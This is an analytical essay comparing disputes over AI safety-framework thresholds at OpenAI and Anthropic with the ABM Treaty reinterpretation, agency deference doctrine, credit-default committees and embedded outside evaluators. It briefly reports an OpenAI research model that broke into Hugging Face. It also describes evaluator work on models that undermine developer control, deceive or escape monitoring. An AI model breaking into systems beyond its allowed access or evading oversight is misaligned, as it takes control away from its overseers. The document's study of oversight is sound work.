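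Both governments knew that lasers or particle beams might one day replace interceptor missiles. They dealt with this in Agreed Statement D, one of several understandings recorded alongside the treaty and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It said that the two sides would discuss and agree on specific limits if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles". The statement refers to the obligation not to deploy ABM systems and doesn't mention development or testing.

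Whether either country could test a laser in space therefore depended on what counted as an ABM system. Article II defines it as a system to counter ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the narrow reading, as it was later called, any system with that function counts, and the list only describes the technology of 1972. A laser that shoots down ballistic missiles would then be an ABM system, and Article V forbids testing one in space. The two countries could still test such lasers at fixed sites on land, but could not deploy them without a further agreement.

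In the letter submitting the ABM Treaty for approval, the State Department (1972) wrote that Article II defined an ABM system "in terms of its function" and that Article V limited development and testing to fixed, land-based systems. Together these statements rule out testing a laser in space, although the letter's passage on future technology discusses only deployment. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird addressed the question more directly in a written answer to a senator who had asked about lasers. He said that the treaty restricted neither research nor lasers for fixed, land-based systems, but did prohibit developing and testing space-based ones. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

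### The 1985 reading

In March 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop weapons, some of them in space, that could destroy missiles in flight. The narrow reading of the ABM Treaty allowed research but would eventually have blocked tests. In October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, disclosed on a Sunday television programme that the administration now read the treaty as permitting development and testing of new technologies, including in space. Under this reading, only deployment would need Soviet agreement.

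Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who was the State Department's legal adviser, made the case for this broad reading. He argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition of an ABM system to the technology of 1972. His best evidence was Agreed Statement D. Article III bans the deployment of all ABM systems except certain interceptors, launchers and radars. If the definition covered all future technology, Article III would already ban the deployment of lasers, and the statement would add nothing. Sofaer concluded that only the statement governed future systems and, because it dealt only with deployment, that the parties remained free to develop and test them.

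He also argued that the Soviets had never accepted an American proposal to ban testing of future technologies. Senator Pete Wilson, who had spent six hours reading the secret negotiating record, went further. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* that American negotiators had tried and failed to get the Soviets to accept the narrow reading, then told the Senate that they had succeeded. If so, the narrow reading would have restrained the United States but not the Soviet Union. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also defended the broad reading.

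Sofaer's argument about Agreed Statement D is serious. It relies on the principle that a reader should give every provision some effect, which also helps OpenAI's critics in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the statement has an effect under the narrow reading too, because it confirms that the ban on deployment covers new technology and explains how the two countries could relax it. Its opening words also count against Sofaer. The parties agreed to it to ensure "fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems outside Article III, and if Article III did not cover lasers, there was no such obligation to fulfil. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow 1989), a critique of the administration's position, notes that Sofaer himself called the narrow reading "plausible".

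### Nunn's review

Sofaer at first claimed that the Senate's records from 1972 supported him. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, checked this claim and reported his findings over three days in March 1987. He found that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate, that both countries had since spoken and acted in line with it, and that the negotiating record did not show what Sofaer said it did. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap* quotes Nunn's charge that the State Department had made a "complete and total misrepresentation" of parts of the record.

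Sofaer conceded that his 1985 analysis had not fully described the 1972 proceedings. In *The Treaty Power*, Joseph Biden and John Ritch, a committee official, report that he said young lawyers on his staff had prepared the analysis and that he had not reviewed the material himself. Biden led the opposition to Sofaer in the Senate, and the essay is openly partisan. But it quotes Sofaer's testimony at length and points out that the Reagan administration had described the treaty in the traditional way in reports to Congress before 1985.

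That left the secret negotiating record, which consisted largely of internal American memoranda. Seventeen months after the administration announced its new reading, Sofaer testified that documents were still turning up in boxes from storage. Most of the senior American negotiators rejected the reading. Only Paul Nitze endorsed it, and he was the only one of them with a post in the Reagan administration.

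Senator Arlen Specter complained in the New York Review of Books that both sides' use of the secret record had "resolved nothing". Private memoranda are weak evidence of a shared meaning because they show only what one side thought at one stage of the talks, and outsiders can't check whether they are quoted fairly. The public explanations from 1972 are better evidence because senators heard them before voting.

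As his factual case weakened, Sofaer relied more on a legal one. He told senators that they had consented "to the treaty that was made, irrespective of the explanations" they had received, though he later said he had meant only the country's obligations to the Soviet Union. In May 1987, he said an explanation could bind a later president only if the Senate had "generally understood", "clearly intended" and "relied upon" it.

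Biden and Ritch objected that nobody could prove the Senate as a whole had understood something, because it is unclear how many senators would have to speak. They also noticed that senators say least about points on which everyone agrees, so Sofaer's tests would have made the most widely accepted readings the easiest to change. The same danger exists with safety frameworks, because readers rarely ask a company to confirm a meaning that seems obvious.

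The administration insisted that it did not have to follow the narrow reading, but it always did so as a matter of policy. In 1987 Congress limited the programme's funding to tests that fitted that reading.

### The Biden Condition

In December 1987, Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,500 miles. Senators feared that a later president might reinterpret this treaty too. If they could not rely on officials' explanations of the treaty, they might have to write dozens or even hundreds of them into the formal terms of their consent.

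On 26 May 1988, the Senate voted 72 to 27 to attach a general rule to its consent, which became known as the Biden Condition. The rule required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" of the president and the Senate at the time of consent. The main evidence of that understanding was the text, followed by the administration's authoritative statements about its meaning. The government could not adopt a different interpretation without a new treaty or protocol approved by the Senate, or a new law. Where there was no common understanding, ordinary American law would apply.

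The president remained the interpreter of the treaty, but he could no longer replace a shared understanding on his own.

Reagan objected in a letter of 10 June 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988). He argued that the condition ranked executive statements above evidence that courts would normally consider, including the negotiating record and both countries' intentions and later conduct. A treaty could then mean different things at home and abroad. He accepted that some executive statements should bind a president, but only if they were authoritative and were part of the basis for the Senate's consent. He also denied that the Senate could use such a condition to change the Constitution's division of powers.

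According to the letter, officials had testified at more than 70 hearings and answered over 1,300 written questions about the INF Treaty. A president might be held to what they said, even though some of the answers could have been wrong or inconsistent. Biden and Ritch replied that a "rule of reason" would apply, so a few conflicting statements would not create a common understanding. They also wrote that Sofaer had never produced a real example of a treaty with two meanings. The ABM Treaty was not one, because the Soviet Union accepted the narrow reading.

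The two branches never settled the constitutional argument. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* later described the power to interpret treaties as exclusively the executive's. In July 1993, however, the Clinton administration told the Senate that it regarded the narrow reading as correct. When President George W. Bush wanted defences that the treaty prohibited, he used Article XV, which allowed either country to withdraw after giving six months' notice and a statement of its reasons. He gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Withdrawal gave Bush more freedom than Sofaer's broad reading would have given Reagan, but it also made clear what the government was doing.

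### Agencies that interpret their own rules

A federal agency must usually publish a proposed regulation and consider the public's comments before adopting it. It can later interpret the regulation without doing either. Starting in 1945, the Supreme Court told judges to accept such an interpretation unless it was plainly wrong, a doctrine now named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997).

In that case, police sergeants in St Louis wanted overtime pay, which their employer did not owe them if they were on a salary. Under a Labor Department regulation, pay was not a salary if the employer could reduce it because of the quality of someone's work. The police manual listed pay cuts as a possible punishment for everyone, and the sergeants argued that this possibility was enough to show they were not on a salary. In a brief the Court had requested, the labor secretary wrote that the possibility counted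 only if the police department actually made such cuts or was significantly likely to. The Court accepted his reading, and the sergeants lost.

The sergeants had also asked for a narrow reading of the exemption from overtime. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that it made little sense to require the secretary to read his own regulation narrowly, since he was free to write it more broadly. But the secretary could reinterpret the regulation without asking for public comments, which he would have had to do to rewrite it. In 2006, the Labor Department told employers that they did not owe overtime to typical mortgage loan officers, and in 2010 it told them that they did. The Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the department could reverse itself without asking for comments.

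The legal scholar John Manning criticised the doctrine a year before *Auer*, in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). Congress writes the statutes an agency interprets, but the agency writes its own regulations. A precise regulation limits what the agency can do later, while a vague one lets it choose a meaning once it knows which one it needs. If judges accept that choice, the agency loses little by being vague. Manning wanted judges to give the agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and an agency that wrote vaguely would then risk having a judge choose the meaning.

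There is little evidence that agencies behave as Manning feared. In *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019), Daniel Walters measured the vagueness of federal rules issued between 1982 and 2016 and found no sign that *Auer* had made them vaguer. Justice Elena Kagan suggested in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that agencies avoid vagueness because they want businesses to obey their rules, and clear rules are easier to obey. A vague rule may also lose in court, or give the next administration a chance to reinterpret it.

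Kagan's answer is less reassuring about AI companies, because a company writes its safety framework to govern itself, while an agency mostly writes rules for other people. Clear wording helps the company's staff, but it also helps critics show that the company has broken its promise, so the incentive to write vaguely that Manning describes is probably stronger for companies than for agencies.

### The conditions in *Kisor v. Wilkie*

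James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, began receiving disability benefits in 2006 and wanted them backdated to his first claim in the early 1980s. His case depended on whether the government had overlooked "relevant" service records when it denied that first claim. The Department of Veterans Affairs interpreted "relevant" to mean records that bore on its reason for the denial. A lower court found the word ambiguous and accepted the department's reading.

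The Supreme Court sent the case back. It voted five to four not to overrule *Auer*, but set conditions that an agency's reading must meet before judges defer to it. The regulation must still be ambiguous after a judge has worked through its text, structure, history and purpose. The reading must be reasonable, represent the agency's official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment", which excludes a position taken merely to defend itself in a lawsuit, and it must not cause "unfair surprise".

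An earlier case, *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), shows how an agency's reinterpretation can surprise the companies it regulates. For decades, drug companies had paid their sales representatives no overtime, and the Labor Department had not objected. The department then said in briefs in private lawsuits that the companies owed the money. The Court refused to defer to the department because the companies could have faced huge bills for conduct it had long tolerated.

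The conditions did not help Kisor. When the lower court reconsidered his case, it decided that the department's reading was the only reasonable one, so it ruled against him without deferring to the department.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a separate doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Court did not overrule *Kisor*, which lower courts continued to apply. But it reasoned that judges must decide questions of law for themselves, and opponents of *Auer* can make the same argument about regulations.

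### OpenAI's clarification under the *Kisor* conditions

Courts don't owe a private company this kind of deference, but the conditions are a reasonable way to judge how much weight to give OpenAI's note that its misalignment safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

| Condition | OpenAI's note |
|---|---|
| Real ambiguity after careful reading | Doubtful, because the framework's appendix favours the critics |
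| A reasonable reading | Probably met |
| An official position | Met, since the company published it in a safety report |
| Expertise | Partly met. Whether a model without autonomy needs the safeguards is a technical matter, but how to read a table is not |
| Fair and considered judgment | Doubtful. OpenAI first published the reading on the day it released the first model affected, though before the watchdog's public complaint |
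| No unfair surprise | A poor fit, because the reading imposed no new duty on anyone |

A judge applying these conditions would probably not defer to OpenAI. The company could fairly reply that it had never published a contrary reading and that it raised the issue itself, but these points don't make up for the timing. OpenAI also relied on an "intended meaning" that it had not published, much as Sofaer relied on memoranda that the Senate had never seen. Readers might still find the note's reasons persuasive, but the fact that OpenAI wrote the framework should not give the note extra weight.

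The last condition protects people who must obey a rule, but the public's usual complaint about a safety framework is that a new reading frees the company from a duty. The Biden Condition fits that complaint better because it protects people who accepted a text because of an earlier explanation. Koplow likewise suggests asking whether a new interpretation creates obligations or releases the government from old ones. Outsiders have much less reason to be suspicious of a company that adopts a stricter reading halfway through a dispute.

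### Publishing an understanding at adoption

A company could avoid some of these disputes by publishing its understanding of a commitment on the day it adopts it. Such statements have a mixed record in arms control. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build more launchers for "heavy" missiles but could not agree on a definition. The American delegation declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets openly rejected this definition and soon tested a missile of intermediate size. Some senators felt misled, but the United States eventually conceded that the Soviets had not broken the agreement.

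A statement about the government's own conduct worked better. In 1974, the Ford administration wanted the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, a ban on using chemical weapons in war. The administration believed the ban did not cover tear gas and herbicides, but promised not to use them first in war except in specified circumstances. Fred Iklé, who led the government's arms control agency, told senators that no formal legal barrier would stop a later president from changing this policy. But he said the policy would be "inextricably linked" with the history of their consent, so abandoning it could have grave political consequences. Koplow wrote in 1989 that American policy and practice had remained consistent with the promise.

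The American definition of a heavy missile failed because it was an attempt to limit somebody who had rejected it. A company that explains its own threshold is in Iklé's position, since it limits only itself and needs nobody else's agreement. Larkfield could make its explanations count with a clause like this:

> When Larkfield adopts a threshold, it will publish notes on what the words mean, with examples. It will follow the text first and the notes second. If Larkfield first publishes a reading after it has begun testing a model that the reading affects, that reading will count only to the extent that its reasons are persuasive. Larkfield will not rely on intentions it did not publish.

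The notes might explain that advice on fixing a failed experiment counts as "substantial help" in making a virus, and that a summary of a textbook chapter does not. Larkfield would then need an open amendment to narrow the phrase to complete instructions.

The text has to take priority, or a company could publish a strict threshold and weaken it in notes that few people read. Larkfield would also need to specify which statements count. The Biden Condition covered only authoritative statements about the meaning and legal effect of the treaty's text. Larkfield could similarly include its notes and formal written answers but leave out remarks in interviews, because its staff would soon stop explaining the framework if everything they said counted.

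Notes written in advance will miss some cases, and Larkfield will sometimes have to offer a new reading while testing a model. The clause allows this if the reasons are good. But if Larkfield's head of safety both proposes the reading and judges the reasons, "the weight of its reasons" will mean whatever the company wants. Someone outside the company therefore needs to judge the reasons.

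## Who decides a disputed threshold

When critics dispute a threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI, the company's employees or board members make the final decision. Outside evaluators see much more of the evidence than they did a year ago, but they can only publish their disagreement. Regulators and courts can impose consequences, but usually long after a model's release. Commercial contracts offer two alternatives. In credit derivatives, a standing committee decides whether a borrower has in effect defaulted, and Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that experts would verify any claim to have built artificial general intelligence.

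### Interpreters inside the companies

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, rules on each risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares in the company. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic needs the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

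The board must also approve amendments, but it doesn't have to approve interpretations. If the officer reads "functionally substitute" narrowly, Anthropic gets much of the effect of an amendment without a vote. The trust could respond by requesting an external review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. But the policy has no procedure for the trust or the board to reverse a reading.

External reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They assess the report's reasoning and redactions, and apart from confidential information they can publish whatever they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Anthropic doesn't have to change a determination if reviewers disagree with it. The firm that does the roughly annual procedural review has a narrower job, and it could find full compliance even if the officer wrongly decided that a model was below a threshold,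 as long as the officer filed every report on time.

Employees have the clearest right to complain. They can report a possible breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and Anthropic must investigate. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure that also lets staff make informal inquiries. But the investigator has to know what the policy requires, and the officer is responsible for interpreting it. An employee might avoid this problem by complaining about the officer's conduct, since at least one director must then receive the report.

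At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board reverses him. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites staff to report "intentional violations" of the company's AI safety policies, along with other misconduct, but it doesn't list honest misreadings of a threshold.

OpenAI's strongest internal check is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 that this committee could require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over an individual model. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) describes safety decisions as "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring".

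The committee's independence is less certain. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical campaign, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors who sit on both boards have to both protect the public from a model and answer to investors who want it released.

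### The committees that decide on defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as missing a payment or forcing lenders to accept worse terms. Thousands of swaps may depend on the same event. If each buyer and seller argued separately about whether the event counted, a bank could lose one case and win another on the same facts.

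In 2009, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that writes the standard contracts, set up regional determinations committees to give everyone the same answer. Traders agreed in advance to accept the committees' decisions. Under the original rules, each committee had fifteen voting members: ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investment firms. A trader could submit a question if at least one member supported it, generally within 60 days of the event. The committee then worked to a timetable measured in business days.

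The committee needed 80% of its votes, or twelve out of fifteen, to decide on a credit event, so four members could block a decision. If they did, three outside experts heard arguments for each answer and decided the question. If more than 60% of the committee had favoured one answer, the experts had to be unanimous to choose the other. Otherwise, two of the three were enough.

The best-known test came in 2012, when Greece asked private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. The European Central Bank had already swapped its Greek bonds for others that would escape the losses. Traders asked the committee whether that swap, or the deal Greece was negotiating with private investors, was a credit event. On 1 March, the committee unanimously ruled that neither was, because neither had yet forced bondholders to accept new terms. On 9 March, Greece used a new law to impose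 the exchange on investors who had refused it, and the committee unanimously ruled the same day that this was a credit event. An auction later set the payout at 78.5% of the amount insured.

After the first decision, some investors feared that Greece could impose enormous losses without triggering the swaps. The legal scholars Anna Gelpern and Mitu Gulati argued in *CDS Zombies* (2012) that the industry's insistence on the contract's text had left it uncertain what swaps on government debt were useful for. But the committee applied the same wording to different facts eight days apart, and traders could see which fact had changed the outcome. OpenAI's critics would have had less to complain about in July 2026 if the company had told them which fact was missing.

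The committees' main weakness is that members vote on contracts in which they may have money at stake. A bank that has sold protection against a Greek default helps decide whether it has to pay. Defenders of the system reply that requiring a large majority makes it hard for one interested member to control the result, and that members' votes are public. These safeguards work less well if most members stand to gain from the same answer, and outsiders cannot check for this because they do not know members' positions. In a 2024 review for the swaps association, the law firm Linklaters recommended adding independent members.

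AI developers would need a different membership. Every swap has a buyer and a seller, so for each firm that gains from a decision, another loses. Five AI developers on a committee, however, might all prefer a lenient reading that they could later apply to themselves. A competitor might like to delay Larkfield's release, but the precedent would then apply to its own releases too. A committee on AI thresholds would therefore need a majority of members with no stake in any developer. It would also need confidential test results for some questions, whereas the Greek decisions depended largely on public documents.

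### From OpenAI's board to a panel of experts

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Its rights covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, so it could end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by applying this vague definition. But OpenAI also depended heavily on Microsoft's money and computers.

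In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would pass it by building systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Wired later reported that this test existed alongside the board's original power, and that Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had passed it.

Even with a specific profit figure, someone must forecast whether a system is "capable of earning" it. Profit is also a poor measure of ability. An ordinary chatbot with enough subscribers might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work, while a system that could design a pandemic virus might earn nothing. The test suited a dispute about dividing profits but would have been nearly useless for deciding when a model needed safeguards.

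In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In their announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them or set a deadline for the panel's decision.

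The panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could verify a declaration of AGI but not make one. That was enough because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to object. With a safety threshold, the developer usually has a reason to stay silent. A similar panel would have had nothing to verify in July 2026, when OpenAI made no determination about the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

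The companies changed the contract again in April 2026, before the panel had ruled on anything. OpenAI would now pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever OpenAI's technology achieved. Replacing an uncertain threshold with a date and a cap is a sensible way to settle payments, but a developer can't do the same with a safety threshold, because a date doesn't measure what a model can do.

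### Evaluators with desks but no vote

In September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic went first, and six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment and can use the tools available to its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators will examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

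On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

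The published terms differ in ways that matter for a disputed threshold:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
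| What the company can remove | Material in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | In its November review, whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether this affected the findings | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

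Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because a developer may reach a threshold months before it releases anything. Under these terms, Transluce could not have told the public what it found in a model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. However, it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to that committee. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the work.

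Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers settled on a lenient reading only after seeing a model's test results, there might be few documents to prove it, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, which would at least warn readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement.

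NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it but whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, where they might learn what they had overlooked. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

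The companies have a real reason to control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. If METR published a training method that made models improve faster, competitors could copy it, which would increase the danger METR was studying. But redactions that protect trade secrets can also make an evaluator's verdict impossible to check. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply METR's unredacted report on AI-accelerated research in a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons on 4 December. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy,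 and asked for one by 11 December.

Under the published terms, no evaluator can issue a binding interpretation of a safety framework. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic's August determination stood. The assessments at OpenAI do not include interpreting the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, and the comparison is fair with respect to access. But bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove them.

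Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* before METR moved in, arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its work still has some value, since it publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report even though it depended on the company for access.

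*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: an outside body must be able to observe what an organisation does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification fails. Embedded evaluators do much of the observing, and a critical report puts pressure on a company to answer, but their only way to impose consequences is to damage its reputation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

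### Public enforcers

The European Union's AI Office has more power than any evaluator. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer still defines its own risk tiers, but they must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The latter requirement resembles Anthropic's promise to define the next level, which the company dropped in 2025. The developer must send the AI Office its framework and any updates, with a changelog giving the reasons. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines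 of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give the AI Office evidence and a way to act on it. But it enforces the AI Act, not a company's promise itself. It might decide that OpenAI had misread its own cybersecurity row and still find the risk acceptable, or accept OpenAI's reading and demand stronger safeguards anyway. The people a threshold protects also have no clear right to a ruling. The act lets companies that build products on a model lodge complaints, and an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a danger. A watchdog can write to either but cannot require an answer.

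New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, much as California's SB 53 does. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers and issue regulations. Regulations that required developers to publish how they interpret their thresholds could prevent some disputes.

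The Federal Trade Commission, which pursued Gateway Learning over its privacy policy, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency's approach to unclear claims would help critics of a safety framework, because under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one is false and misleads customers.

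Under that approach, OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that it had intended the more lenient reading of its cybersecurity row. The agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's capability thresholds. It would be easier to bring a case over a company's advertisements and public assurances. Anyone can report a company to the agency, but the agency decides whether to act.

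Securities law gives investors a right to sue, though for a different kind of harm. A developer's statement that its model has not reached a threshold is often an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. If Larkfield told investors that it believed its model was below a threshold but omitted that its outside evaluator had concluded the opposite, an investor could argue that the omission made the opinion misleading.

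The investor would seek compensation for a fall in the share price, not safeguards on the model. Investors might profit from a lenient reading that let Larkfield release the model sooner. Securities law can therefore help make a company describe its determinations honestly, as Anthropic's amended filings suggest, but it does not prevent the company from setting a weak threshold and describing it honestly.

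### What each decider lacks

No existing body combines independence, evidence and speed with the power to bind a developer:

| Decider | Independence | Expertise | Access to evidence | Speed | Power to bind | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's officer and chief executive | Low | High | Full | Days | Yes, inside the company | Employees |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partial | Some safety specialists | Internal, plus Transluce's full findings | No public deadline | Can halt a release | Transluce, about its assessment |
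| Embedded evaluators | Partial, since the company controls access | High | Deep but selective | Weeks or months | None | Nobody has a right to a ruling |
| Credit derivatives committee | Low for many members | High | Mostly public documents | Days | Yes, by prior agreement | Traders, with a member's support |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI panel | Promised | Promised | Not announced | No announced deadline | Yes, between the two companies | Only OpenAI could start the process |
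| EU AI Office | High | Own staff and a scientific panel | Can demand documents and test models | Probably months | Orders and fines | Some companies, and the scientific panel |
| New York | High | New specialist office | Documents and investigations | Months or years | Penalties | The attorney general decides whether to sue |
| Federal Trade Commission | Independent of developers | General | Subpoenas | Often years | Orders, after a settlement or a case | Anyone, without a right to action |
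| Courts in investors' lawsuits | High | General | Company documents, if the case goes far enough | Years | Damages | Investors with losses |

There is reason to be cautious about giving embedded evaluators a binding vote, even though they already have expertise and access. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make safety claims in a standard form that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator who ruled on such a claim would often replace one opaque judgement, the company's, with another. If evaluators could stop a release, a company might also admit fewer of them or show them less.

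That objection is much weaker when the dispute is only about what the words mean. In February 2026, a panel could have read OpenAI's table and appendix and decided within days, without secret evidence, whether misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. Its answer would have bound OpenAI for the next model too. Deciding whether the research model behind the July breach was Critical would have required access to the model and taken much longer.

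Larkfield could therefore start with a panel that decides only what the threshold means. The panel might take questions from employees, evaluators and outside groups if at least one member thought they were serious, and answer within ten business days. If the panel could not agree, Larkfield would follow the stricter reading. A public promise has no counterparty to enforce it, so Larkfield would also have to sign a contract with an independent nonprofit that could ask a court to enforce the panel's answers. Larkfield would still decide whether its model met the threshold, but it could no longer reinterpret the threshold to get the result it wanted.

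## How to detect a change of meaning

A panel like Larkfield's can rule on a disputed reading only after somebody has noticed it. Edits to a safety framework are fairly easy to find, but outsiders can detect a new reading of unchanged words only by learning how the company applied those words to particular models, or by asking the company to apply them to hypothetical ones.

### Redlines and archives

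A redline shows every change of wording, however the company describes it. In April 2026, Anthropic called version 3.1 of its policy a pair of "minor updates" that did not significantly change the substance. One changed the threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.0 had described as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is much harder to double. The redline shows the new words, but only a reader who knows the subject will see that they rule out the easier way of reaching the threshold.

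Redlines are least useful for a complete rewrite because they would mark nearly everything. In May 2026, Anthropic's page listed redlines for several small revisions but none for the two rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. For a rewrite, a table pairing each old duty with its replacement would be easier to use than a redline. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, comes close by setting two versions side by side.

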